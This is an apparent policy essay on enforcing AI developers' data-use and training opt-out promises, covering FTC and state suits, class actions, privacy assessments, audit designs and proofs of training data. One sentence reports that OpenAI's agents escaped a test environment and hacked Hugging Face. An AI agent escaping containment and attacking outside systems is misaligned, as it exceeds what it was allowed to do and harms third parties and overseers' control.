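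The orders on model deletion support the critics. Everalbum had to destroy its models, while Amazon could keep the ones it already had. A court would have had to reconcile those results, but the FTC didn't. Solove and Hartzog are right that settlements help a company predict what the FTC will do, but settlements are a much poorer guide to what a judge would do if the company refused to settle.

The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a similar view in 2015, in a data security case against the hotel company Wyndham. It found that past consent orders were of little use for working out what Section 5 required, though companies could at least learn from past complaints which practices the FTC considered unlawful.

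None of this matters much if a developer simply trains on chats it promised not to use, because the FTC can rely on the 1983 test and on rulings in contested cases such as the one against Corpay. It has less to rely on when the question is new. No court appears to have decided whether an exception on a secondary page can keep a broad promise about training from being deceptive, or whether paying contractors to rate a chat counts as training on it. A developer with enough money at stake could contest either point.

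### What a first false claim costs

Settlements also carry less weight than rulings when the FTC seeks civil penalties. Section 5(m)(1)(B) of the FTC Act lets the agency seek them from a company that has never been under an order, but only if the FTC has already condemned the same practice in an administrative case against someone else and issued a final order "other than a consent order". The company must also have actually known that the practice was unlawful. The FTC usually establishes this knowledge by sending the company a notice describing the earlier decisions. Even then, the company can insist that the FTC prove the facts again in court.

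The exclusion rules out GeoCities, Everalbum and nearly every other privacy case, but the FTC has found a few older decisions it can use. In September 2023 it sent notices to five tax preparation companies about misusing information that people had given in confidence. It relied partly on a 1970s case against Beneficial, a lender that prepared customers' tax returns and used the information to sell them loans. The FTC could send a similar notice to chatbot developers, since people also confide in chatbots. But a court might doubt that using confidential information to train a model is the same practice as using it to sell loans.

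The Intuit ruling could make new decisions of this kind rare. If the FTC has to bring its deception cases in federal court, winning there won't produce the administrative order that Section 5(m)(1)(B) requires.

Refunds have also become harder to get. For decades the FTC obtained them through lawsuits under Section 13(b), until the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that out in AMG Capital in 2021. Section 19 of the Act still allows refunds and damages, but for a broken promise the FTC must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Deliberately ignoring opt-outs might meet that test, but using a faulty filter probably wouldn't.

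Section 19 also generally requires the FTC to start its case within three years of the violation. For OkCupid's 2014 transfer of photos, that deadline would have passed before the public learned of the transfer in 2019.

A company can still agree to pay, as Ring did. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes another example, an advertising service called "Active Listening". Its sellers claimed to target ads using conversations that smart devices picked up with their users' consent. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of e-mail lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. One seller, a media conglomerate, agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller companies agreed to pay $25,000 each. The sellers had allegedly overcharged for a product that didn't exist, which gave a clear basis for calculating a payment. It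 is much harder to say what a developer should refund to someone who used a free chatbot.

Take the faulty filter that let 100,000 opted-out adults' chats into a training set. For a first violation of Section 5 alone, the civil penalty would be zero. If the developer had already been under an order forbidding such misstatements, and a court counted each user as one violation, the maximum would be

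100,000 × $53,088 = about $5.3 billion

A judge would almost certainly impose far less. Still, the main financial effect of a first case is the threat of a penalty in a second, unless the developer has also broken a rule that carries its own fines, such as the children's privacy rule.

### How federal policy has moved

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC canceled a year-old order under which Rytr had agreed to stop selling its review-writing service for 20 years. The FTC had charged in 2024 that the service gave people the means to deceive, because it wrote product reviews full of specific details that its users had never supplied.

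Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* says the commissioners reversed course because they decided the service had lawful uses as well as unlawful ones and found no evidence that anyone had published a false review written with it. According to DiResta, they also noted that the complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew or had reason to know its customers would break the law. At the time the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans, although the law provides for five.

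This reasoning wouldn't protect a developer that broke its own promise, because a data-use claim is the developer's own statement, whereas the case against Rytr concerned what its customers might write. But the reversal counts against the idea of a common law of settlements, because the FTC set aside an order after a change of leadership without any court finding it wrong.

Perkins Coie also saw the FTC losing interest in the use of personal information to train models. The agency's remaining AI priorities were exaggerated product claims and the protection of minors. A broken promise about training data is the sort of plain deception the current leadership says it wants to pursue, but it concerns a subject the agency had been moving away from.

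On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC reasons that consumers expect a chatbot to aim for accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it steers the answers toward another goal without telling them. An ordinary mistake wouldn't count as deception. A company could protect itself by disclosing the other goal clearly, but not by burying it in its terms of service.

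Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to protecting consumers. The objection is serious because the FTC would have to judge which answers a company had distorted, including answers about politics. It does not apply to a case over training data, because the FTC can find out whether a chat entered a training set without deciding whether anything in the chat was true.

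The proposal's disclosure standard could help in such a case. If a company can't hide its chatbot's goals in the fine print, it probably can't hide the exceptions to its opt-out there either. But a policy statement only describes how the FTC intends to apply the law, and courts don't have to follow it.

In late September 2026 the leading AI developers made safety commitments at the White House. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce them. The commitments are voluntary, but a company that advertises a voluntary commitment and breaks it may be deceiving its customers. The FTC has used this theory before. In 2025 it finalized an order against the web hosting company GoDaddy, partly for misrepresenting its compliance with Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transatlantic data transfers.

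But GoDaddy allegedly misstated what it was already doing, while a commitment is a promise about the future. A company that meant its promise and later failed to keep it hasn't necessarily misled anyone. The FTC would have a better case if the company kept advertising the commitment after breaking it, but it would still have to show that the commitment mattered to consumers. Data-use claims are easier to enforce because a privacy policy describes current practice and stays on the website.

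By that autumn Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original Rytr order, was stressing that existing law covers what AI agents do. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic fit this change of emphasis, but they are not yet a case.

### The state suits against OpenAI

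State attorneys general face fewer limits than the FTC. Every state has its own law against deceptive practices, often modeled on Section 5, and most of these laws allow penalties for a first violation. In November 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million to settle claims that it had misled users about location tracking. A state doesn't need the FTC's permission to sue, and a change in federal policy doesn't cancel the state's orders.

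On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, share counsel and repeat long passages across their complaints. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the eight attorneys general hope to put their cases before local juries by suing separately.

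The states mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They also allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. The emphasis varies by state, and none of Arizona's five counts is about collecting data.

Montana's complaint has the most to do with data. It relies on the state's general privacy law. It alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise location data without consent, and that it used "dark patterns", designs that push people toward choices they might not otherwise make. Montana's law requires a company to get consent before using design features that significantly extend a minor's time on a service. If the minor is a child, a parent must give that consent.

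Montana can win on these counts without showing that any statement was false. OpenAI could have described its data collection perfectly and still lose if it lacked the required consent. Careful wording is therefore less useful as a defense, but a win for Montana also wouldn't settle whether OpenAI honors its training opt-out. The hardest question may be what OpenAI knew, or should have found out, about its users' ages.

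Arkansas alleges that OpenAI violated a state law on children's and teenagers' privacy in how it collects, uses and retains minors' data, including collection for targeted advertising. Because the claim covers retention, it could give the state a reason to ask for deletion records. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from processing minors' data without notice, parental consent, a way to opt out and real limits on how much it collects, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

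The eight states are seeking civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt some testing of advanced models. The penalties sought are up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, Stanciuc reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). That response answers the safety allegations better than the data allegations. None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law.

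### The class action over children's data

The day before the eight states sued, a parent of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in a federal court in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT draws health information, family details, photos and voice recordings out of children, and that OpenAI trains its models on this data. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI never had valid permission, because under California law the terms that children accept by clicking "Continue" are void, so their case doesn't depend on a broken promise.

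The plaintiffs rely on two statutes. Under one, a minor's assurance that a parent has agreed doesn't count as consent. The other bars minors from delegating power and from making contracts about personal property outside their immediate possession or control. If the terms are void, so is their arbitration clause, which would keep the case in court. The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who, since November 2022, clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then gave ChatGPT at least one token of data.

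The argument about void contracts has failed before. Young Facebook users relied on the second statute when they sued over the use of their names and pictures in advertisements, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in 2015. The OpenAI plaintiffs have another argument under the parental consent statute, but they would still need to show that OpenAI owes them something for the data.

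What they want is a share of the company. They compare OpenAI to someone who steals grapes and makes wine, and say the victim should get the value of the wine. Each child's share would depend on how many tokens that child had contributed. Suppose a court divided a child's 100,000 tokens by a training set of 20 trillion and accepted the complaint's figure of $1 trillion for OpenAI's value:

100,000 / 20 trillion × $1 trillion = $5,000

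A million such children would be owed $5 billion. The sum assumes that every token is worth the same and that OpenAI's whole value comes from its training data, rather than partly from its engineers, computers and customers. It also assumes that OpenAI trained on the chats. But the demand addresses the same problem as model deletion without taking the chatbot away from anyone else.

### What private plaintiffs have to prove

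Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so private plaintiffs sue under contract law, state consumer and privacy laws, or wiretapping statutes instead. They usually have to prove things that the FTC does not have to.

Users who sue for damages in federal court must first show an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly labeled thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that people whose files the bureau hadn't sent to anyone couldn't sue for damages in federal court over the false labels. A user whose deleted chat stayed on a server but was never read might face the same objection.

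Recent rulings show how specific a plaintiff has to be. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's alleged tracking of private messages because the plaintiffs hadn't specified what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced, though they may amend their complaint. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that the plaintiffs lost because they hadn't shown that Meta's tracker obtained anything personal or embarrassing. Someone suing over a training opt-out should therefore identify particular chats and explain what was private in them.

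Plaintiffs who claim that a company misled them generally also have to show that they relied on its statements. Few people read privacy policies, so this defeats many claims. A training opt-out is better evidence of reliance than a policy, because a person who turns the setting off and keeps chatting has acted on the promise beside it. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a judge found Anthropic's marketing of how much use its top Claude plans allow "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case continue. The ruling didn't decide whether the advertising was false, and the case wasn't about data.

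Consent is a common defense, as in OpenAI's answer to the suit over trackers in ChatGPT, but it works only for practices the user agreed to. A developer could hardly argue that people who switched training off had consented to it, unless one of its disclosed exceptions applied.

Arbitration clauses can keep a case out of court, but they don't bind the FTC or the states. Two rulings against xAI show that whether such terms bind a user can depend on how the sign-up screen presents them. In August 2026 a judge refused to move a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas because neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. In October another judge refused, for a similar reason, to send a dispute over subscription renewals to arbitration, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid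 to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports. Neither judge decided whether xAI had done anything wrong. But if users never properly agreed to the terms, xAI will also find it harder to argue that they consented to the data practices described in them.

Because one person's loss is usually small, most of these suits make financial sense only as class actions. A judge may refuse to certify a class if the case depends on what each user knew. According to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*, plaintiffs suing over data collected through Google's Chrome browser failed to get a class certified and went on with individual claims, most of which survived Google's attempt to have them dismissed.

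People who all switched off the same setting have more in common. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Google had invaded the privacy of some 98 million people by collecting data from their apps when they had turned off a tracking setting. The jury awarded the class about $425 million, and Google said it would appeal. The award came to a little over $4 per person, but the total was nearly 19 times the penalty Google paid the FTC over Safari.

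## Auditing a company under an order, and what an AI audit would need

An order changes little unless someone checks that the company obeys it, and the FTC has too few staff to inspect every company. Many privacy orders give much of this work to an assessor. Google and Meta are each under a 20-year order of this kind, and both now offer chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to be under any FTC privacy order, so no assessor checks how they handle chats.

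### What an assessor does

Google's 2011 order and Facebook's 2012 order required each company to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside firm assess it every two years. Each company chose and paid its own assessor, and both chose PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting firm. An FTC official predicted that an assessment might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

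The company first wrote management assertions, which stated what its program achieved, and listed the controls, or procedures, that supported them. Facebook's program had nine assertions and 61 controls, according to its letter to the FTC (Facebook, 2015). PwC then tested the controls. If a control required privacy training for new employees, for example, an assessor might interview the person in charge and look up the training records of 40 recent hires.

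Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) that this process can become circular, because management asserts that its program is reasonable and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify it. She quoted a security expert who compared a similar process to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. In another expert's example, which she also quoted, an assessor checks that the company has a policy against weak passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with one.

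Google's assessments covered seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. The public version of the 2012 assessment covered all of Google's products in 22 pages. That version didn't mention the Safari tracking, although the assessment covered the period when the tracking took place.

Gray also found no sign that the assessors had mapped where users' data went inside the companies, or had listed the companies' privacy promises and checked each one. An AI developer could pass an assessment like that while training on chats it had promised not to use.

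The FTC had led people to expect more. David Vladeck, then director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, said auditors would make sure the companies were meeting the commitments in their privacy policies. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that an audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, whereas an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself.

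The FTC has released the assessments only with heavy redactions, mainly to protect confidential business information. Facebook said the part missing from its first assessment contained trade secrets and didn't alter the findings, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. Gray wanted the FTC to publish more, because an assessor that relied too heavily on its client's word would then risk its reputation. She also suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessor while the company paid.

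Maureen Ohlhausen, then a commissioner, defended the assessments in a 2015 dissent, arguing that the FTC shouldn't fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. This seems fair to a company that hired a competent firm and made the fixes it asked for, but only if the assessor examined the practice in dispute. Gray had seen only the redacted versions, so the assessors may have done more than she could tell. Facebook's first assessment covered samples of its data as well as its written policies. Gray accepted that an assessment based on management's assertions could look much like an audit if it were detailed enough.

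### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The FTC later said it had charged Facebook with eight privacy violations, including deceptive claims about users' control over their data. The 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access it gave outsiders to users' information, or what it did to verify outsiders' privacy protections.

In 2014 a researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. EPIC dates the illicit collection to 2014–2016, within the periods that PwC assessed.

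Facebook's executives learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated the data, according to CBS News, but the company didn't tell the affected users at the time. PwC's next assessment, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (quoted in EPIC, 2018).

It isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC what had happened. PwC either missed one of the largest known failures in Facebook's history because nobody mentioned it, or knew about the failure and apparently thought it didn't change the conclusion. In PwC's defense, Facebook had stopped most apps from collecting friends' data by the spring of 2015, so its controls may have been better during most of this period. But PwC had also approved the program for the previous two years, when the quiz was collecting the data.

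The FTC's staff did question the assessments, though about a different problem. In 2015 they complained that PwC's report left it unclear how Facebook had dealt with the privacy effects of buying other companies, according to e-mails obtained by EPIC (2018). They raised a similar concern in 2017.

Facebook replied that it considered the effect of every acquisition and applied its controls where appropriate. The FTC had addressed its questions to Facebook, so PwC sent its explanation to the company, which it called "our client". PwC wrote that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, unless they used Facebook's controls, because the order required a privacy program only for Facebook. If PwC read the order correctly, the gap came from the FTC's order.

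In March 2018 newspapers reported on the data with help from a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and the FTC opened an investigation. Five years of assessments had given the public no warning.

### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the 2012 order, without admitting or denying most of them. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also rewrote the rules for assessors.

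Facebook still selects the assessor, but a committee of independent directors and an FTC official must both approve the choice. Facebook can't remove the assessor without the committee's consent. It must disclose all material facts to the assessor and may not mislead it, so hiding an incident like Cambridge Analytica from the assessor would itself violate the order. If outsiders misuse the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's terms, the company must report the incident within 30 days of confirming it.

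The assessor must identify gaps, list the evidence for each finding and explain why that evidence is sufficient. No finding may rest primarily on what management says. The FTC can obtain the assessor's documents within ten days, and the assessor can't withhold them as privileged, though Facebook can still withhold privileged material from the assessor. The new program also covers WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014.

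These terms answered many of Gray's criticisms, and the first assessment under them was less favorable. The consulting firm Protiviti wrote the assessment, which covered six months and ran to more than 230 pages. It said that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. In its covering letter, Facebook (2021) stressed that Protiviti had found "the key foundational elements necessary for an effective program". Both statements can be true of a program that was six months old. The public can't judge how serious the gaps were, because the FTC redacted most of the details from the letter.

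The FTC says it relied on the assessor's findings when it proposed tightening the order in May 2023. The proposal would have barred Meta from using minors' data for advertising or algorithms. It would also have barred Meta from launching a product until the assessor confirmed that the company's privacy program had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

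The American Action Forum, a policy group, objected that the FTC was relying on a 2021 report when a newer one was probably due that summer. The report's age weakens it as evidence of Meta's practices in 2023, but doesn't show that Meta had closed the gaps. Tying product launches to an assessor's approval would also put great pressure on one private firm. The company under the order would have even more reason to look for a lenient assessor, and nearly all large programs have some weaknesses.

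Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the case, and an appeals court revived its challenge on May 16, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). The settlement consists of a court order imposing the penalty and a revised FTC order containing the privacy rules. The government argues that the FTC can modify its own order (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Meta says the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

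The dispute still appears undecided. If Meta wins, the FTC may need a judge's permission to add new checks to a settlement like this one. A future order against an AI developer should therefore specify from the start what the assessor must test.

### Twitter's phone numbers

Twitter, now called X, came under an FTC order in 2011 after intruders took control of accounts. The order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information and required an outside assessment every two years for ten years. The government later alleged that from 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. More than 140 million people supplied this information.

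Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter order. Nothing public suggests that an assessor caught the problem in the six years it lasted.

The Twitter case resembles a broken training opt-out more closely than Cambridge Analytica does, because Twitter collected data for one purpose and used it internally for another. An assessor could have found that Twitter stored phone numbers securely and still missed that the advertising system was using them. Tracing a single phone number through the company's systems might have revealed that use.

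Assessors can also come under pressure from the regulator. In 2023 X asked a court to end or change the 2022 order. It cited testimony from a partner at its former assessor, Ernst & Young, who said it felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the assessment's outcome before the work began. The court refused the request, but companies would probably make this complaint more often if the FTC hired and directed assessors, as Gray proposed.

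### An audit of the training opt-out

An auditor testing the claim "we do not train on opted-out chats" would first have to define when an opt-out takes effect, which exceptions the company disclosed, and whether training includes using contractors' ratings of a chat. The auditor should base these definitions on what users were told, because if the company wrote them, it would again be setting the standard for its own audit.

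The auditor then needs a list of every training run during the period. The company can supply one, but the auditor should compare it with records of the jobs run on the company's chips and with its bills for rented computers. This comparison could still miss training that a contractor did on its own machines, or a small run hidden among thousands of experiments.

The auditor next checks the opt-out flag, the database entry that records a user's choice. They pick users who changed the setting, including some who did so just before a training set was assembled, and trace each flag from the settings page to the code that selects chats for training. They should run the code the company used at the time, with a saved copy of the settings from that date. If the company keeps only each user's current setting, the auditor can't tell who had opted out when the chats were selected. Tracing a few hundred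 flags could also miss a fault that affects only one country or an old version of the phone app.

If the training set still has an identifying number for each chat, a computer can check every chat against the opt-out history. This is the most powerful check because it doesn't rely on a sample. But it can't find chats whose numbers the company removed during anonymization, or text that another model generated from users' chats.

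For those, the auditor has to search by content. They draw a random sample of opted-out chats and look for each one in the training sets. If a share *f* of opted-out chats got through and the sample contains *n* chats, the chance of finding none is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If one in every 10,000 opted-out chats was used, an auditor would need to look up about 30,000 opted-out chats for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was. If the auditor found none and the company held a billion opted-out chats, up to about 100,000 could still plausibly have been used. The calculation also assumes that the search finds every match, but Shen and colleagues warn that a simple text search misses paraphrases and translations.

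Canaries help measure how good the search is. Months before the audit, the auditor plants them in chats on ordinary-looking accounts, some opted out of training and some not, without telling the company which ones. The auditor then searches the training sets directly, so the test doesn't depend on whether a finished model memorized anything. Finding the canaries from accounts that allow training shows that the search works, and finding any from opted-out accounts reveals a breach unless an exception applies. But new test accounts may not go through the same systems as five-year-old accounts, and a filter may remove the canaries while letting real chats through.

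The auditor needs deletion logs because someone may opt out after the company has copied a chat but before it starts training. The auditor uses the logs to check that the company removed the copy in time, then searches the training set for it. The greater risk is that the company has deleted the whole training set, which may be good for privacy but leaves the auditor nothing to search. An order should require the company to keep at least a list of the chats in each training set, with the date it selected them and each user's setting on that date.

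Interviews can uncover faults that these searches weren't designed to find. The auditor should speak separately to the engineers who wrote the filter, the people who repair it when it fails, and the contractors who handle chats, and ask each about specific incidents, such as the last time an excluded chat reached a training set. But staff may not know about a fault, or may be afraid to mention one with a company lawyer in the room.

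The final report should state how many runs and chats the auditor checked, how many opted-out chats they found, and how many they could have missed, instead of calling the controls effective. These numbers wouldn't help a competitor much, so the company would have little reason to redact them.

### Who can see what

A company can also agree to give an evaluator access without an order. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested some developers' models before release under such agreements.

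An invited evaluator can reach its own conclusions, but the company decides what to show it, may insist on redactions, and can decline to invite it again. Access to an unreleased model also doesn't include access to its training data, so testing the model wouldn't show whether the developer had excluded opted-out chats.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Without the developer's consent, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and, if necessary, seek access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't require developers to honor a training opt-out. National data protection authorities handle most broken privacy promises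 in Europe.

| Who checks | How they get access | What they can examine | Can they test the opt-out promise? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user | An ordinary account | Their own chats and settings, and the model's answers | Hardly at all | Whatever the user publishes |
| An academic tester | Several accounts with planted canaries | The model's answers, and traces of the canaries in them | They may prove a breach but can't confirm compliance | The methods and results |
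| An FTC assessor | An order against the company | Internal records and staff, as far as the order and the assessor's plan extend | Yes, if someone makes it part of the assessment | A redacted report |
| An evaluator admitted by agreement, such as METR | The company's invitation | What the company agrees to show | Only if the agreement includes training data | A report that the company may redact |
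| The European Commission | The AI Act | Documents, the model and possibly its source code | Only indirectly, for example by checking a developer's published data summary | Formal decisions, without business secrets |

An assessor has the best access for this purpose, but the FTC has to win or settle a case before it can appoint one. A developer could volunteer for the same audit earlier. The audit would be more convincing if the developer gave up the right to choose what the auditor published.

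### Public summaries of training data

California and the EU now require developers to publish information about their training data even if nobody suspects them of breaking the law. AB 2013, a California law in effect since January 2026, requires a high-level summary that includes whether the data contain personal information. The EU requires a summary in a standard format, which the Commission issued in July 2025. The format includes a question about whether the developer trained on users' interactions with its models.

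Neither summary can show whether a developer honors its opt-outs. A developer that trains on chats has to answer yes to the EU's question in either case, whether it used everyone's chats or only those of people who agreed. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, because the law requires less information than its purpose demands. To find out whether a developer used their data, a person needs what the paper calls membership access, a service for checking whether a particular document was used. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one.

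Membership access would work well for chats. A user could log in and ask which training sets included their conversations, and the login would stop strangers from asking about other people's. The answer would still come from the developer, so an auditor would have to check it against the training data.

The summaries published under AB 2013 give little detail. OpenAI lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources. Google covers all its generative AI services in one brief statement, which says that some datasets include personal information. Anthropic gives the most detail, but Shen and colleagues consider it still not enough to protect anyone's personal data. Lawmakers had weakened the bill after industry objections, replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary".

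Shen and colleagues also describe an enforcement gap, which they illustrate with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the government later stopped checking labels by random sampling. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure. A full disclosure could expose the developer to copyright or privacy suits, so publishing too little may cost it less.

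The EU is better placed because it has a standard form, a responsible regulator and much larger fines. But the regulator still has to find out that a summary is false before it can punish the developer, and it will rarely be able to do that from the developer's model alone.

Even an accurate summary may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. When the US began requiring food labels to declare sesame, more products started listing it, partly because companies faced little risk from declaring too much. A developer can similarly write that its data may include personal information, whatever it uses. If every leading developer writes the same thing, users can't avoid the practice by switching chatbots.

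xAI sued in late 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets, and that competitors benefit more than consumers do. xAI has a point about how little consumers learn from these summaries, but more specific disclosures would be a better answer than none. Such a summary is also a data-use claim in its own right. If a developer wrote that it had used no consumer chats and an auditor found some, the FTC could treat the summary as deceptive.

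### Proving what a model was trained on

A developer could in principle prove what it trained on without showing anyone the data. Before training, it would publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the training set. Changing even one letter of the data gives a different hash, so the developer would be committed to that exact dataset. It would then have to prove that it built the model from that dataset and nothing else.

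Training consists of many small updates. In its simplest form, each one is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × gₜ

Here θₜ is the model's list of numbers before the update, η sets the size of the step, and gₜ is the direction of change calculated from a small batch of training examples. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that it calculated gₜ correctly from examples in the committed dataset, without revealing the examples or the model. Proving every update this way would cover the whole training run.

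Proving every training update would take too long to be practical for a large model. A 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove one update of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates one after another would take nearly three years, and leading chatbots are far larger than that model.

Repeating only parts of the training takes less computing. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the auditor reruns some of the segments between copies to see whether the results match. But if the developer used opted-out chats in only one of 1,000 segments and the auditor reruns 50 at random, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking that segment. Small differences between computers also mean that a rerun may not match exactly even when the developer is honest. The auditor therefore has to allow some margin, which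 a dishonest developer could exploit.

Hardware might provide the evidence more cheaply. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which code it ran. The chip could block training on any data that didn't match the published hash. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines this idea for governments that want to check each other's AI development. It also considers devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure a data center's power use so that it can be compared with the declared training.

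Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually work, but they also think companies or states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The chips' suppliers might not be trustworthy, and many of the devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. The proposals also concern thousands of chips running for months, while a developer could fine-tune a model on chats with far less computing power. Such a system might therefore verify the main training run and miss the fine-tuning.

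Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the model came from the committed dataset. The developer would also have to prove that the dataset contained no opted-out chats. Comparing hashes would find exact copies, but if the developer had removed a name from a chat or corrected a spelling, the hash would no longer match. The proof would therefore need a reliable record of where each piece of text came from, and cryptography can't guarantee that an employee or a program labeled the text correctly.

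Developers could start keeping such records now. For each training set, they could store a list of its sources and the users' settings, publish a hash of the list, and let an auditor inspect it later. The hash would stop the developer from secretly rewriting the list after a complaint. It would also help expose accidental faults like the ones in Amazon's deletion system, though a developer could still lie when it first made the list. Baker and colleagues' proposals for interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers address deliberate lies, and they are closer to ready than their hardware proposals because they need no new technology.
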